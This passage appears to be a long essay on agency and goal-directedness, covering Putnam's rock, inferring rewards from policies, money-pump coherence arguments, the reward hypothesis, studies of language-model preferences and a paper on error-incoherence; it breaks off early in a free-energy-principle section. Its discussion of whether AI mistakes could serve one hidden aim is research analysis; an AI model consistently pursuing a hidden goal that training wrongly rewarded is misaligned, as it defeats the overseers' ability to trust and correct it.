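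Chalmers objects that the rock lacks the right dispositions. For a system to implement an automaton, being in state $a$ must reliably lead to state $b$, however the system came to be in $a$. Had a cloud passed over at 12:03, the rock might have gone into a state with no label. The automaton may also have a rule, such as "C leads to D", for a state that never came up that day. A real implementation would have gone to D if it had been in C, but Putnam's labels don't cover C. Chalmers concludes that Putnam has matched only a trace of the automaton, meaning the states it passes through on one run. He doesn't rely on the objection that "in $s_1$, $s_3$, $s_5$ or $s_7$" is not a natural physical state, because he doubts that anyone can draw an objective line between natural and unnatural states.

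Suppose a thermostat switched a heater on, off, on and off again one night. Anyone can divide a rock's night into four periods and label them "on", "off", "on" and "off" too. But if someone had opened a window during the second period, the thermostat would have switched the heater back on, while the rock would have made no matching change.

### Repairing the proof, and blocking the repair

Chalmers then repairs Putnam's argument. His version assumes that the rock has a clock, which is any part that reliably runs through a series of states, and a dial, which is any part that stays where someone sets it (a scratch on the surface will do). For example, an automaton might have the rule that A leads to B, B leads to A and C leads to A. With the dial at 1, the labels for the clock's ticks are A, B, A, B and so on. State C never comes up in that sequence, so with the dial at 2 the labels are C,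 A, B, A. This second sequence makes it true that if the system had been in C, it would have gone to A. Every object with a clock and a dial therefore passes the stricter test for every automaton without inputs.

Chalmers takes this as a reason to stop describing minds with automata that have no inputs. Such an automaton can only go through a fixed sequence of states. Inputs make its behaviour branch, and the clock and the dial are then no longer enough to implement it.

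A system with a dial and a record of every input so far implements every automaton that gives the same outputs in response to the same inputs. Chalmers imagines one machine that always outputs zero and another that works out whether each number it receives is prime and then outputs zero anyway. If the first machine has a dial and a record of its inputs, it counts as implementing the second. By the same reasoning, a thermostat with these two parts would count as implementing an automaton that tests numbers for primality while controlling the heater.

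His solution is to require structure inside the states. In what he calls a combinatorial state automaton, a state is a list of components. Each component must occupy its own region of the physical system, and the system must behave correctly for every combination of their values. A fake implementation can still pass if every component stores a record of all the others, but the records then grow exponentially. With three components, they triple in length at each step, so after 100 steps they are about $5\times10^{47}$ times their original length, which is too long for any rock to store.

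If this is right, the claim that a system runs a particular program can be false, and it is false of the rock. Chalmers allows that a computer may run several programs at once and that an observer can choose which to talk about, but he holds that whether the computer runs any one of them is objective. This answers Searle as well as Putnam, because Searle's wall almost certainly lacks the dispositions required to run WordStar.

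Chalmers lists two unresolved problems. The gigantic fakes remain logically possible, and he thinks a better definition would exclude them. The rule about separate regions may also be too strict, since ordinary computers move data around their memory as they work.

Shagrir argues that if one system can run several automata at once, it might have several minds at once, and he takes this to undermine the idea that computation is sufficient for a mind. Chalmers accepts that two minds could share one machine. *Counterfactuals cannot count* (Bishop, 2002) defends a weaker claim, that over a limited time every open system implements the trace of a program. Chalmers had already granted something close to this. Whether a trace could be enough for experience remains an open question, and it is hard to see how a transition that never happened could affect what someone feels. Chalmers mentions that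 Tim Maudlin raised this difficulty in 1989, but leaves it for another occasion.

A forum post, *Refuting Searle’s wall, Putnam’s rock, and Johnson’s popcorn*, argues that a list of consecutive integers would serve as well as the rock, with integer $N$ standing for step $N$ of the program. Such a mapping only gives a trace, a list of the program's steps. As with the all-or-nothing utility function, someone has to work out the behavior first and then attribute it to the object.

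### One policy, opposite goals

AI researchers Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann proved that we can't work out a system's goals from its policy alone. This holds even if we know the policy completely, including what the system would do in situations that never arise.

They split a policy into two parts. A reward function $R$ says how good each outcome is, and a planner turns a reward function into a policy. A rational planner picks the policy with the highest expected reward, and an anti-rational planner picks the one with the lowest. Imagine that a thermostat has three possible rules, with these results in a particular house:

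| Rule | Comfortable hours a day ($R$) | Reward with the sign reversed ($-R$) |
|---|---|---|
| On below 20 degrees, otherwise off | 23 | −23 |
| Always on | 6 | −6 |
| Always off | 2 | −2 |

A rational planner that values comfort picks the first rule because 23 is the highest number in its column, and an anti-rational planner that values discomfort picks it because −23 is the lowest in its column. Moving the thermostat to another house doesn't distinguish the two planners, since they will agree there too. A third possibility is a planner that ignores rewards and always produces the first rule, combined with a reward of zero for everything.

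The natural response is to prefer the simplest explanation. Measure simplicity by $K$, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a thing. Any planner $p$ and reward $R$ that together yield the policy $\pi$ also provide a way to compute it, so

$$K(\pi)\le K(p,R)+c_1,$$

where $c_1$ is the small fixed cost of the instruction "run the planner on the reward". Now let $p_\pi$ be the planner that ignores rewards and always outputs $\pi$. Describing it takes little more than describing $\pi$:

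$$K(p_\pi,0)\le K(\pi)+c_2.$$

Combining the two gives $K(p_\pi,0)\le K(p,R)+c_1+c_2$. The explanation in which the system has no goals is therefore at most slightly longer than the best rival, however complicated the policy is. Reversing the signs of both $p$ and $R$ adds little more than two minus signs to the program. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that the explanation we want is probably longer than these degenerate ones, because it contains extra information about which parts of the behaviour are preferences and which are mistakes.

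"Rationally seeks comfort" and "anti-rationally seeks discomfort" are equivalent descriptions for predicting the thermostat, but the difference matters to someone who wants to help. An assistant that inferred a reward from a person's behaviour and then maximised it would serve that person very well if it inferred $R$ and as badly as possible if it inferred $-R$.

A more realistic case is a smoker who says she wants to quit but lights another cigarette. Perhaps she values smoking and plans well, or perhaps she values her health and has poor self-control. Her smoking fits both explanations, and so might her saying that she wants to quit, since speech is also behavior that a planner can produce. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that we need assumptions about what counts as a mistake, and that observation alone won't provide them. People make such assumptions about one another all the time.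 Assuming that people usually do better than chance at getting what they want rules out the anti-rational planner, but it doesn't settle which explanation of the smoker is right.

### A principle that nobody can refute and nobody should want

Asking whether one framework is better than another is worthwhile even if neither rules anything out. Beren Millidge, a researcher who has written about the free energy principle and the charge that it is unfalsifiable, has an example that shows why.

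Physicists can derive an object's motion from the principle of least action. The action is a single number for a whole journey, calculated by adding up a quantity called the Lagrangian over the time the journey takes. For an object with no forces on it, the Lagrangian is its kinetic energy. Suppose a 2-kilogram object travels 4 metres in 2 seconds. At a steady 2 metres a second, its kinetic energy is 4 joules throughout and the action is 8. If it instead covers 1 metre in the first second and 3 in the next, the action is 1 + 9 = 10. The steady journey has the lowest action of any, so by the principle the object moves at a steady speed.

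Millidge says nobody can refute the principle of least action, because one can presumably find a Lagrangian to fit any law of motion. He then invents a rival, the principle of prime action, under which objects move so that the action is a prime number. Nobody can refute this either, because one can add a constant to the Lagrangian to make the action prime. Adding 1.5 joules gives the steady journey an action of 11, and adding 0.5 joules gives the uneven journey the same action.

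The two principles differ in how much we have to specify to use them. Under least action, kinetic energy serves as the Lagrangian for every journey of every free object. The prime principle needs a new constant for each journey, and we can't choose it until we know what the journey was. Millidge suspects that prime Lagrangians would generally be far uglier than the usual ones, though he says he hasn't done the mathematics. He suggests comparing principles by the length of the program needed to specify the laws under each. He also points out that least action led physicists to Noether's theorem, which connects symmetries with conserved quantities such as energy, while prime action hasn't led to any discoveries.

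We can distinguish these two principles by their simplicity, although we couldn't distinguish Armstrong and Mindermann's planners that way. The planners' descriptions differ in length by a small fixed amount, but the prime principle requires a longer description with each additional journey.

### Agent or device

Laurent Orseau and colleagues use the same kind of comparison to decide whether to call something an agent. They describe a system in two ways. As a device, it is a mapping from inputs to outputs. As an agent, it is something that optimises a function, and its behaviour follows from what it optimises. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each description from the behaviour alone:

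$$\frac{P(\text{agent}\mid\text{behaviour})}{P(\text{device}\mid\text{behaviour})}=\frac{P(\text{behaviour}\mid\text{agent})}{P(\text{behaviour}\mid\text{device})}\times\frac{P(\text{agent})}{P(\text{device})}.$$

The paper tests this on an object moving around a simple grid. The thermostat can illustrate the comparison, using made-up description lengths and a prior probability that halves with each extra bit. Describing the thermostat as a device might take 20 bits. Describing it as an agent might take 60, because that description would need a model of the room, a target temperature and a planner. Both descriptions predict the heater's behavior perfectly, so the device description is more probable by a factor of $2^{40}$, or about a trillion.

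But the agent description can be shorter for a cleaning robot that returns to its charger from any square of a 10-by-10 floor. If the device description has to list one of four moves for each square, it takes 200 bits. The agent description takes about 7 bits to specify the goal square, plus perhaps 100 for the map and the planner.

The all-or-nothing utility function amounts to the goal "do exactly what this table of moves says." That goal has to include the table, so the agent description is longer than the device description. This approach therefore classifies the twitching robot as a device.

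The method's results depend on the description language, because description lengths do. More things would count as agents in a language with a ready-made word for "planner". Orseau and colleagues accept this and call their definition relative. The agent description also assumes that agents plan reasonably well, and Armstrong and Mindermann say that this kind of assumption cannot be derived from observation.

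### Changing what the actions do

A different approach is to experiment on the system. *Discovering when an agent is present in a system* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines agents as systems that would change their policy if their actions affected the world differently.

In their example, a mouse stands on the middle of three squares and can go left or right. Cheese is at one end, and the floor is icy, so the mouse sometimes slips and ends up on the side opposite the one it aimed for. The experimenter changes how icy the floor is, or how often the cheese is on the right, and checks whether the mouse's policy changes. If the mouse slipped to the opposite side most of the time, a mouse that wanted cheese would aim away from it.

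A further experiment reveals the mouse's goal. If the experimenter stops the mouse's position from affecting whether it gets cheese, the mouse has no reason to adjust to the ice, because it did so only to get cheese. Kenton and colleagues turn this reasoning into algorithms that use experimental results to produce a diagram showing which variable is a decision and which is a utility.

This test excludes some systems. The twitching robot fails because it would twitch in the same way whatever its twitches did. The thermostat also fails, though less obviously. It responds when the room gets cold, but it does so by following a fixed policy, without changing it. If the heater were replaced with a cooler, so that "on" lowered the temperature, the thermostat would still switch the cooler on in a cold room and leave it running as the room got colder.

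But if the experimenter had told the manufacturer about the cooler before its engineers designed the thermostat, they would have reversed the rule. The thermostat would then have had a different policy because its actions had different effects. So whether the thermostat passes depends on when the experimenter makes the change and whether the engineers count as part of the system.

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues address this by treating agency as a matter of degree. One dimension is how fast a system adapts. A person who feels cold can quickly put on a coat, while a species evolves thicker fur slowly. They also consider how many options a system has, how much its actions affect and how consistently it pursues a goal over time. On their ranking, a human is more of an agent than a fish, and a fish more than a thermostat, which controls only the output of a heater. Systems can rank differently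 on different dimensions. AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, is more consistent than humans but has far fewer options.

The test still can't distinguish $R$ from $-R$, because a rational mouse that likes cheese and an anti-rational mouse that hates it would adapt to the ice in the same way. The experiment does show that the mouse's policy depends on cheese, which behaviour in a single setting might not show.

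### Agency relative to a frame

MacDermott and colleagues add that agency is relative to the variables in the model. If a gardener's sprinkler breaks, he has no agency in a model that contains only the sprinkler and the grass, though he can still walk around the garden. In 2025 David Abel and colleagues argued more generally that any measurement of a system's agency depends on a frame of reference. An agent is supposed to have a boundary, actions that originate inside it, a goal, and behaviour that adapts, and they argued that each of these properties depends on choices the observer makes.

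The thermostat illustrates all four. We can draw its boundary around just the plastic box or include the engineers. The switching starts in the box if we ignore whoever set the dial to 20 degrees. The thermostat has a goal if we allow any utility function, but perhaps not if the goal must explain more than the switching rule does. Whether it adapts depends on which changes we count, since it adapts to cold rooms but not to the cooler.

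Agency can depend on a frame of reference without being arbitrary, just as speed does. A seated train passenger may be moving at 100 kilometres an hour relative to the track and not at all relative to the seat, and both statements are facts. But physicists can convert a speed from one frame to another, and it isn't clear what the corresponding conversion for agency would be. If one laboratory calls a system an agent and another doesn't, they may be measuring the same thing in different frames or measuring different things.

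A frame can also be plainly wrong. *To Throw a Stone with Six Birds* (Tsiokos, 2026) uses its own framework to measure, in bits, how much a system's actions affect later outcomes in a small simulated world. One bit corresponds to a free choice between two distinguishable outcomes. The paper includes a control case in which an outside schedule drives the system. A model that treats the schedule as the system's own choice assigns the system one bit of control, while the correct model assigns it zero. Someone who mistook a heater on a timer for a thermostat would make the same error, and could discover it by opening a window and checking whether the heater responds to the cold.

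## Expected utility and reward as theories of what agents pursue

Nobody has to read a utility function off an agent's behaviour after the event. In a theorem from the 1940s, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern started from an agent's preferences and worked out exactly which ones a utility function can represent. The theorem is about lotteries, which are options that lead to each of several outcomes with a known probability. (A certain outcome counts as a lottery with a probability of 1.) Write $A\succsim B$ when the agent likes $A$ at least as much as $B$. There are four axioms:

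1. Completeness: for any two lotteries, $A\succsim B$ or $B\succsim A$. If both hold, the agent is indifferent.
2. Transitivity: if $A\succsim B$ and $B\succsim C$, then $A\succsim C$.
3. Continuity: if $A\succsim B\succsim C$, some mixture of $A$ and $C$ is exactly as good as $B$.
4. Independence: $A\succsim B$ if and only if $pA+(1-p)C\succsim pB+(1-p)C$, for any $C$ and any probability $p$ between 0 and 1.

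*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) uses food to explain the last two. Suppose that a woman prefers an apple to a banana and a banana to chocolate, and that a coin toss gives her an apple on heads and chocolate on tails. Continuity requires that for some weighting of the coin, perhaps 70 per cent heads, she value the toss exactly as much as a banana. Independence requires that if two coins have the same weighting and both give her chocolate on tails, she prefer the one that gives her an apple on heads to the one that gives her a banana.

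By the theorem, preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if some utility function ranks every lottery by its expected utility. The zero and unit of the scale are arbitrary, as they are for temperature, so we can set the apple at 1 and chocolate at 0, which puts the banana at 0.7. We can now predict choices she hasn't yet made. She should prefer a 40 per cent chance of an apple to a 50 per cent chance of a banana, if she gets chocolate otherwise, because 0.4 is more than 0.35. If she doesn't, her preferences violate at least one axiom.

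This works only because we fixed the list of outcomes first, so nobody can rescue the theory by redescribing them, as with the traveller's sunburn. The theorem applies to exactly those agents whose preferences satisfy the axioms, but it gives no reason to think that any particular agent's preferences do.

### The argument from exploitation

AI researchers have an argument meant to place advanced AI systems in that domain. It has two premises:

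1. An agent whose preferences break an axiom will accept some series of trades that leaves it worse off by its own standards and no better off in any respect.
2. Sufficiently capable AI systems will not accept such trades.

It follows that their preferences will satisfy the axioms, and so, by the theorem, that they will behave as if maximising expected utility.

Suppose an agent prefers a blue bicycle to a red one, a green one to a blue one, and a red one to a green one, and will pay £5 for each improvement. It starts with the red bicycle and £100. It pays £5 for the blue one, £5 for the green one and £5 to get the red one back, which leaves it with the bicycle it started with and £85. This series of trades is called a money pump, and after six rounds of it the agent has the red bicycle and £10.

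An agent that saw all three trades coming might refuse the first. Johan Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) therefore sets a stricter standard, under which the agent must be otherwise rational, must know in advance what choices it will face, and must still end up paying for something it could have kept for free. Meeting this standard takes more elaborate sets of trades than the ones in my bicycle example.

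### Preferences with gaps

The philosopher Elliott Thornley disputes the first premise in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023). AI safety researchers had often written as if mathematicians had proved it. Thornley went through the theorems they cited and found that none of them proves the premise. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem doesn't mention exploitation. The "Dutch book" arguments do involve sure losses, but they constrain only an agent's beliefs, not its preferences. The complete class theorem assumes completeness and transitivity.

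The remaining arguments are the money pumps, which depend on assumptions that might be false. Gustafsson's pumps for transitivity, independence and continuity all assume that the agent's preferences are complete, so the case for these three requirements depends heavily on whether a money pump can establish completeness.

Thornley argues that an agent can have incomplete preferences even if it always chooses something when it has to, because there are two ways to lack a preference. One is indifference. A person offered two pots of ten dollars each will be indifferent between them, and adding a dollar to either pot will make her prefer that one. The other is a preferential gap, which completeness rules out. A person choosing between a Fabergé egg and her long-lost wedding album may have no preference, and adding a dollar to the egg may not give her one.

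In the standard money pump against preference gaps, she can first take the egg with \$100 or move on (the dollar amounts are mine). If she moves on, she can take either the album or the egg with \$99. Since she has no preference between the album and either version of the egg, she might move on and then take the egg with \$99, which leaves her a dollar worse off than if she had taken the first offer.

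Thornley points out that she *might* do this, but her preferences don't require her to. She can follow a rule never to choose an option she likes less than one she has already turned down. Under this rule, she can't take the egg with \$99 after turning down the egg with \$100, so she takes the album. That choice goes against none of her preferences.

The rule never forces her to act against a preference if she can foresee her options. Suppose the remaining options are $X$ and $Y$, and the rule forbids $X$ because she turned down something better, $A$. The rule would make her act against a preference only if $Y$ were worse than $X$. But then $Y$ would also be worse than $A$, so she would have kept $A$ if she had seen this coming. The proof assumes that her strict preferences are transitive, that she knows which trades are coming, and that she can reason backwards from the last one. Given those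 assumptions, the rule makes her immune to every money pump for completeness.

Other rules do worse. John Wentworth, another writer on agent theory, suggested that an agent with gaps should trade only for something it strictly prefers. Such an agent can't lose its dollar by swapping the egg for the album and back. But suppose it holds the egg and can trade it for the album, then trade the album for the egg plus a dollar. It refuses the first trade because it doesn't strictly prefer the album, so it misses the dollar. Whether gaps hurt an agent therefore depends on how it handles them, and a critic who considers only a short-sighted rule will overstate the harm.

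The best reply to Thornley that I know of distinguishes an agent's internal workings from its behavior. Someone who trades the egg for the album and then refuses the egg with \$99 acts as if she valued the album as highly as the egg with \$100. She may have incomplete preferences and remember her earlier choices, but an observer could describe her behavior with a utility function.

This is right about a single run of choices but fails over several separate runs. If her first choice of the day is between the album and the egg with \$99, the rule permits either, and she may well take the egg. An agent that valued the album as highly as the egg with \$100 would always take the album. A defender can let the utilities depend on what she has previously turned down, but that is a step towards utility functions that fit any set of choices. The reply is stronger for a system that runs for years without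 a fresh start, since every option it turns down restricts what it may do later.

Another critic challenged Thornley to describe a powerful, economically useful system that has incomplete preferences and isn't obviously foolish. Thornley replied that he was working on it. The request is reasonable, because his argument shows only that we can't rule out gaps in AI systems' preferences by pointing to exploitation, not that AI systems will have them. But the theorem doesn't apply to an agent with even one gap.

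### Whether it pays to be unexploitable

The philosopher Adam Bales doubts both premises. He adds, about the first, that nobody has a true money pump for continuity. The closest case is an agent that will pay a penny to remove a 10 per cent risk of some disaster, and the same amount to remove a one-in-a-billion risk or any smaller one. This may be unwise, but it isn't a guaranteed loss.

Bales focuses mostly on the second premise. The argument is that developers will work hard to make AI systems competent and will keep the competent ones, so if exploitability makes a system less competent, we should expect this process to remove it. Bales accepts that this argument has some force, but not that the process will remove exploitability entirely.

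He starts with organisations that have survived stiff competition. Company boards often decide by majority vote. Suppose that three directors have to choose a site for a factory:

| | First choice | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | Z | X | Y |
| Bob | X | Y | Z |
| Carol | Y | Z | X |

The board prefers X to Y by two votes to one, Y to Z by two to one, and Z to X by two to one. This is the same kind of cycle as in the bicycle example, though each director's own preferences are transitive. Such cycles presumably don't ruin companies, since boards still vote.

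Perhaps the reason inconsistent preferences don't ruin companies is that this kind of exploitation is rare. Somebody has to know the cycle, want to use it, and be in a position to offer the trades. Real swindlers mostly lie, threaten, or know more about the stock market than their victims, and satisfying the four axioms doesn't protect against that. Making a system's preferences consistent also takes work that could have gone into teaching it finance, and calculating expected utility over finely detailed descriptions of the world takes more computation than any machine could perform. Bales also cites evidence that many animals come closer to satisfying the axioms than humans do, which counts against the idea that intelligence brings consistency.

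I find this persuasive against the premise as stated. Bales's own weaker version survives, in which pressure for competence pushes AI systems towards the axioms, most strongly in situations that they often meet and where somebody could actually exploit them. This describes a tendency, and we would need measurements to know how far it has gone in any particular system.

### What a reward can express

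Reinforcement learning trains a system by giving it a numerical reward for what it does. Richard Sutton, one of the field's founders, proposed that everything we mean by goals and purposes comes down to maximising the expected total of such a reward, an idea known as the reward hypothesis. In 2021 David Silver and colleagues made the bolder claim, quoted by Bowling and colleagues, that intelligence and all its associated abilities "can be understood as subserving the maximization of reward".

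Silver's claim is attractive because a system in a complicated world can't collect much reward without perceiving, remembering and planning, so perhaps nobody needs to build those abilities in separately. But whether a system needs them depends on the world and the reward. A system needs no intelligence to earn one point for every second it stays motionless. The phrase "can be understood as" also makes the claim weak, because once a system has an ability, it's easy to think of some reward that the ability would help to maximise. A researcher could test a stronger version by fixing the reward and the environment in advance, then checking which abilities training produces. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) leaves to future work whether reward can produce the right attributes of cognition as well as the right behaviour.

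Bowling and colleagues examined Sutton's narrower hypothesis and sought the exact conditions a goal must meet for a reward to express it. Their result is a good example of how to state a theory's limits explicitly.

They treat a goal as a preference ordering over probability distributions of histories, since luck also affects what happens. If that ordering satisfies the four axioms, there is a utility $u$ for histories, and the reward for each step can be the amount by which the step increases $u$. But this reward may depend on everything that has happened so far, in which case a system would need to remember all of it to compute the reward.

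Practitioners usually want a Markov reward, which depends only on the latest observation and action. For this, Bowling and colleagues need a fifth axiom. Let $t$ be a single step, and let $t\cdot A$ be that step followed by the future $A$. In terms of utility, the axiom requires

$$u(t\cdot A)-u(t\cdot B)=\gamma(t)\,\bigl[u(A)-u(B)\bigr],\qquad 0\le\gamma(t)\le1.$$

So if the same step comes before two futures, it may shrink the difference between them but can't reverse it. (They state the axiom using only preferences between lotteries, so that nobody has to assume a utility function first. When $\gamma(t)=1$, for example, the agent must be indifferent between an even chance of $t\cdot A$ or $B$ and an even chance of $t\cdot B$ or $A$.) They prove that the five axioms hold if and only if there is a Markov reward $r$ with

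$$u(t\cdot h)=r(t)+\gamma(t)\,u(h),$$

where $h$ is the rest of the history. The factor $\gamma$ is a discount on later rewards, which here can vary from step to step.

Some ordinary goals break the fifth axiom. Suppose a robot has to serve fish to one diner and meat to another, and it doesn't matter who gets which. If it serves fish first, it should serve meat second, and if it serves meat first, it should serve fish second. Changing the first dish reverses the ranking of the options for the second, which the axiom forbids, so no reward that depends only on the current plate can express the goal. This is easy to fix by including the first plate in what the robot observes when it serves the second.

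Constraints cause a deeper problem. For example, an electric taxi might be meant to carry as many passengers as possible, provided that on average its battery doesn't lose charge from day to day.

| Type of day | Passengers | Change in charge |
|---|---|---|
| Slow | 6 | 0 |
| Fast | 10 | −2 |
| Charging | 0 | +2 |

A slow day is better than a fast one because fast days break the constraint. But an even mix of slow and charging days averages 3 passengers with charge to spare, while an even mix of fast and charging days averages 5 and just meets the constraint, so the mix with fast days is better. This reversal violates independence. Bowling and colleagues give a more abstract example of the same kind, and another in which a constraint violates continuity.

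Caution can also take a goal outside the domain. In one of their cases, chance first gives the system a reward of 0 or 1, and it then chooses a second reward of 0 or 1. Let its objective be the average total minus three times the variance. If it always takes 1, the total is 1 or 2 and the objective is 1.5 − 0.75 = 0.75. If it takes whichever reward it didn't get the first time, the total is always 1, the variance is zero and the objective is 1. The second policy is better, but a system that sees only its current situation can't follow it. Adding the first reward to the observation fixes that. (A dislike of variance can break independence too, and extra observations are no help there.)

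Completeness excludes goals whose parts can't be compared, and Bowling and colleagues mention justice and mercy as possible examples. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) concludes that anyone who accepts the reward hypothesis can no longer represent incomparable goals.

I like that a designer can use this result before training anything. She can check a goal against the axioms, see which one it violates, and often learn what to change. If the goal satisfies them all, an efficient algorithm constructs the reward. The theorem doesn't provide an error estimate of the kind we have for Newton, so it won't help much with a goal that almost satisfies the axioms. It also applies to the designer's preferences as well as the agent's, and a reward that perfectly expresses what she wants doesn't guarantee that the trained system will pursue it.

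### Asking language models what they prefer

Researchers infer the preferences of a language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, by asking it questions. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) assembled 500 short descriptions of possible states of the world, such as "You receive a pet parrot". They showed 23 models two descriptions at a time, asked which state each model would prefer, and told it to reply only "A" or "B". They repeated the questions and swapped the order of the options to estimate how likely each model was to choose each option.

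They then fitted a utility function that allows for some randomness. Each outcome has an average utility $\mu$ and a variance $\sigma^2$. To predict how often a model will choose $x$ over $y$, they divided the gap between the two averages by the combined spread,

$$z=\frac{\mu_x-\mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2}},$$

and took the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $z$. If the averages differ by 1 and both variances are 0.5, for example, $z$ is 1 and the model should choose the better outcome about 84 per cent of the time.

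The fit improved as models got larger. In the largest, fewer than 1 per cent of randomly sampled triples of outcomes formed a cycle. Choosing once at random between each pair would produce cycles in a quarter of triples. The researchers also offered lotteries, such as an even chance of \$100 or nothing, and found that the utility of a lottery was closer to the average utility of its outcomes in more capable models. Finally, they asked open questions, such as which painting the model would save from a museum fire. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60 per cent of the time.

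This is real evidence of order, because a fitted utility function could have failed to predict choices it wasn't fitted to, and for small models it did much worse. The evidence on completeness is weaker. Mazeika and colleagues measured how confidently a model chose, and took greater confidence as a sign of completeness. But a model that may answer only "A" or "B" can't report a preferential gap. To find one, an experimenter has to improve one option slightly and see whether an even split becomes a clear preference, as with the egg and the album. Researchers who later built a test around slightly improved options concluded that language models' values are still some way from fully coherent.

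Critics have mostly questioned what the answers mean. Mazeika and colleagues used them to calculate exchange rates, and reported that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. *Frontier LLM race sex exchange rates* objects that such estimates depend heavily on the wording of the prompt. It cites experiments by the blogger Nostalgebraist, which suggest that models interpret some of the questions differently than the researchers intended. "Which would you prefer?" could mean "Which would you rather hear on the news?" or "Which would you bring about if you could?", and a person might well answer those two questions differently.

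Critics also objected to the use of forced choices. Defenders reply that economists do the same with people, and that someone who is indifferent will split her answers between the options, which the fitted model handles correctly. I think that's a fair reply about indifference, but it doesn't settle whether an AI model that picks "B" in a questionnaire would act the same way while booking flights or managing a server.

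### Newer tests

Researchers have since tested the axioms more directly, with mixed results. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) used six checks on models' choices between portfolios. The models largely passed, and most did almost perfectly on completeness. But some didn't treat two identical portfolios alike, because they favoured an option for its position or label. Gemma 4 scored 0.000 on this check and Qwen 3 14B scored 0.001. As a group, the models did worst on the independence of irrelevant alternatives, which requires that adding a third option doesn't change how someone chooses between the first two. Gemma 4 scored 0.122 on this and Qwen 3 14B scored 0.322. Despite its name, this condition is different from von Neumann and Morgenstern's independence, which is about mixing lotteries.

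Models chose less consistently on moral questions. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) presented five models with choices between moral principles, at six levels of severity and in two orders, for a total of 60 sets of choices. The choices fitted a single ranking in 36 sets. Only 8 sets passed when the test also required the model to choose the higher-ranked principle at least nine times in ten. GPT-5.2 did best, with choices that fitted a single ranking in 10 of its 12 sets.

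*Revealed Rationality* (2026) reviews a study that tested language models against all four of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms and found widespread violations, though models did substantially better when they reasoned longer before answering. It also describes working Dutch books and money pumps that researchers built against language models. The second premise of the exploitation argument is therefore false of at least some current systems, but this doesn't refute the premise, which is about more capable ones. The improvement with reasoning and with size fits Bales's weaker version quite well.

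Some of the tests make it too easy to satisfy the axioms of expected utility theory. For its independence and continuity tests, *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) instructs the model to act as an agent that maximises money. This makes the lotteries easy to rank, but the tests then measure whether a model can follow expected utility theory when told to. A person who scored well on the same tests might still have cyclic preferences about where to live.

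So the tests don't show that current language models meet the theorem's conditions, and several show that particular models don't. The theory may still be useful for them, because a utility function that predicts most of a model's answers to one kind of question is a good summary of those answers. But we don't have an estimate of how the error grows when the questions change. Reversing two options or making a dilemma more severe can make the function fit poorly, and both are small changes compared with going from a questionnaire to a month of unsupervised work.

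### Consistent mistakes and scattered ones

One may also ask what happens when a model gets something wrong. If it fails in the same way every time, it might be pursuing the wrong goal, whereas failures that differ each time suggest that it isn't reliably pursuing anything. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measure the difference with an old statistical identity:

$$\text{error}=\text{bias}^2+\text{variance}.$$

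Hägele and colleagues call the share of error that comes from variance "error-incoherence". Suppose two kitchen scales weigh a bag of flour that is exactly 10 kilograms. The first always reads 12, so its squared error is 4, all of it from bias, and its error-incoherence is 0. The second reads 9 half the time and 11 the other half. Its average is right, so its squared error of 1 comes entirely from variance, and its error-incoherence is 1.

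They asked several models, including Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini and o4-mini, each question at least 30 times. The tasks included science questions, software repairs and questions about AI risk. In all the tasks, error-incoherence was higher when models reasoned longer or took more actions. Harder questions lead to longer reasoning, which could explain this on its own, so the researchers also split the answers to each question into a shorter and a longer half. The longer half was markedly more incoherent, though about equally accurate.

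The effect of model size was less clear. In the Qwen3 family, larger models made more consistent errors on easy questions and less consistent errors on the hardest, although the second trend was noisy. The researchers also trained small models to imitate, step by step, a procedure that finds the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function. As these models grew, bias fell faster than variance, meaning that they learned the right target sooner than they learned to reach it reliably.

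Hägele and colleagues infer that advanced AI is more likely to cause something like industrial accidents than to pursue a wrong goal consistently. RobertM replied in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* that the share of error due to variance doesn't measure how large the error is. A model with a variance of one in a thousand and a bias of one in a million would count as extremely incoherent despite being nearly perfect. My second scale has the same problem, because it gets the worst possible score even though it is the better scale. RobertM also notes that a broken model that always gives the same answer would count as extremely coherent.

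In the discussion below that post, the paper's authors agreed that the word "coherence" had confused people and that some of their writing had overstated what the results implied about superintelligence. The revised paper uses "error-incoherence" throughout. The authors stood by their results and argued that if a powerful model goes wrong, it's better for its mistakes to vary from one occasion to the next than for all of them to serve one hidden aim. I agree, but we could learn little about hidden aims from their tasks, because each had a known right answer and the researchers believed that training had rewarded more or less the right thing. They acknowledge that where training rewards the wrong thing, bias could come to dominate as models improve.

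*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* questions the split into shorter and longer answers. For many questions, a short chain of plausible reasoning may lead to only one or two of the options, while a long chain can lead to any of them. Longer answers would then vary more because of the questions, regardless of the model. Sampling more answers to the same questions wouldn't show whether the questions or the model caused the extra variation.

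None of this measures whether a model satisfies the utility axioms, although the word "coherent" appears in both literatures. A chess program could rank every possible result of a game in accordance with the axioms and still blunder at random, so all its error would be variance. The agent with the bicycles could make the same three trades every time, losing £15 each round, and show no variance.

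## The free energy principle and the systems it covers

Unlike expected utility theory, which starts from choices, the free energy principle starts from physics. It treats anything that stays distinct from its surroundings as if it were making inferences about them. In *A Free Energy Principle for a Particular Physics*, Friston (2019) attempts a theory of every "thing", though "in a tongue in cheek way", and tries to derive quantum, statistical and classical mechanics from the same starting point. His example goes from a solar system down to a planet, a city, its commuters, their brains and single cells, each a thing made of smaller things.

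A thermostat is simple enough to serve as an example throughout the derivation. The room's temperature is the external state, the thermometer's reading is the sensory state, the heater's output is the active state, and the voltage in the controller is the internal state. We measure all four as deviations from their usual values.

### Random motion and surprisal

Let $z$ stand for all four quantities together. The derivation starts from the equation

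$$\frac{dz}{dt}=f(z)+\omega,$$

where $f$, the flow, is how the system tends to change from each state, and $\omega$ is random noise such as draughts. The noise must follow a bell curve, fluctuate much faster than the system does, and affect each part independently.

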